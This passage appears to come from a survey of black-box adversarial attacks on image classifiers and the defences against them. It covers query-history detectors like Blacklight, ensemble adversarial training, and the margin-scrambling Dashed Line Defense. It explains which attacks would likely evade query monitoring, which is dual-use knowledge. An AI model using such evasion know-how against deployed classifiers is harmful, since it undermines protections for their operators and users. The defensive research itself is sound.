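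The PGD test probably overstates how well Blacklight would detect a generator. PGD approaches its final perturbation in small steps, so its queries are very similar to each other. A generator's first query already contains a nearly full-size perturbation, and it may be the only query the attack makes.

Monitoring should help more against targeted attacks, where learned attacks still need more queries. TREMBA averaged between 853 and 1,210 queries per image for the target class "tench", and all the queries for an image are versions of the same photograph. If Stateful Detection classified them as similar, it would raise roughly 17 to 24 alarms per image. Blacklight might flag the attack during the first round of 20 samples. Whether the fingerprints would match depends on how much the decoder changes the pixels between queries, and none of the five attacks in Blacklight's main tests uses a learned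 decoder.

One test in *Stateful Detection* combines queries with a surrogate. The attack trained a small network on the target's outputs for inputs near a single image, then used that network to compute a perturbation. It triggered only 82 detections in 8,192 queries, but it succeeded on 14% of images, and only as an untargeted attack. This surrogate learns from scratch for each image, so the result is weak evidence about TREMBA or CG-Attack, which train before the attack and without querying the target.

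Moraffah and Liu's generator needs up to a million queries for training, but these are newly generated images rather than versions of one photograph, so a defender may not be able to detect them by their similarity. Charges and rate limits are probably a greater obstacle to the attacker.

Because monitoring cannot stop a successful first query, both teams combine it with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the model on perturbations computed for several other networks. Chen, Carlini and Wagner tested this on CIFAR-10 with perturbations from a surrogate trained on the same data as the target. Under a one-step gradient attack, an ordinary model misclassified 73.8% of the images and the adversarially trained model 14.4%. Under a second transfer attack, the error rates were 59.1% and 16.4%.

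The trained model already misclassified 14.6% of unaltered images, so the transferred perturbations added almost no errors. But an ordinary model misclassified only 7.8%, so this protection lowers accuracy for every user. Huiying Li and colleagues report similar success, finding that no perturbations from a substitute model worked. Neither test used a generator trained on several adversarially trained surrogates, which would probably transfer better.

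### Defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still publishing defences that mislead the search and defences that monitor queries. *Dashed Line Defense*, published in 2026, shows that AAA is weaker than it seemed. AAA's developers had designed a second version, AAA-sine, to withstand attackers who know about the reversed trend. In their tests with 100 queries, adaptive attacks lowered its accuracy by only about two points, to 76.4%. In the newer paper's ImageNet tests, a different adaptive attack lowered it from 61.7% to 41.5%.

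*Dashed Line Defense* also alters the margin, but in a way that is meant to leave no stretch of the curve for an attacker to follow. It cuts each interval into narrow strips. In every other strip the reported margin falls as the true margin falls, and in the strips between them it rises. The reported values also jump between a high and a low level. With the settings in the paper's illustration (intervals of length 8), some true and reported margins are:

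| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 5.2 | 0.8 |
| 4.4 | 5.5 |
| 3.6 | 1.3 |

An attacker who reaches a true margin of 5.2 is shown 0.8 and then rejects true margins of 4.4 and 3.6, although they are closer to success. An attacker who accepts higher values would also accept changes that move the image away from success. The paper reports that this defence kept higher accuracy than AAA and random noise on ImageNet, even under the strongest adaptive attacks it tested. Those attacks came from the defence's own developers, as they did for AAA-sine, so independent tests could find lower accuracy.

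*Dashed Line Defense* leaves the predicted class unchanged, so it has no effect on label-only attacks. By the same reasoning, it cannot stop a generator whose first perturbation already changes the class. *Random Logit Scaling* and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) are also aimed at score-based attacks.

*Dashed Line Defense* cites two detectors from 2025 that monitor the history of queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tests its detector against an adaptive attack, which succeeded only by adding a lot of visible noise. It also argues that existing detectors would probably flag attacks that learn a distribution of adversarial images, such as the certifiable attack by Hong and colleagues, because learning the distribution requires querying the target with many similar images. The same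 argument would apply to NAttack, but not to CG-Attack's flow, which learns from surrogates before the first query.
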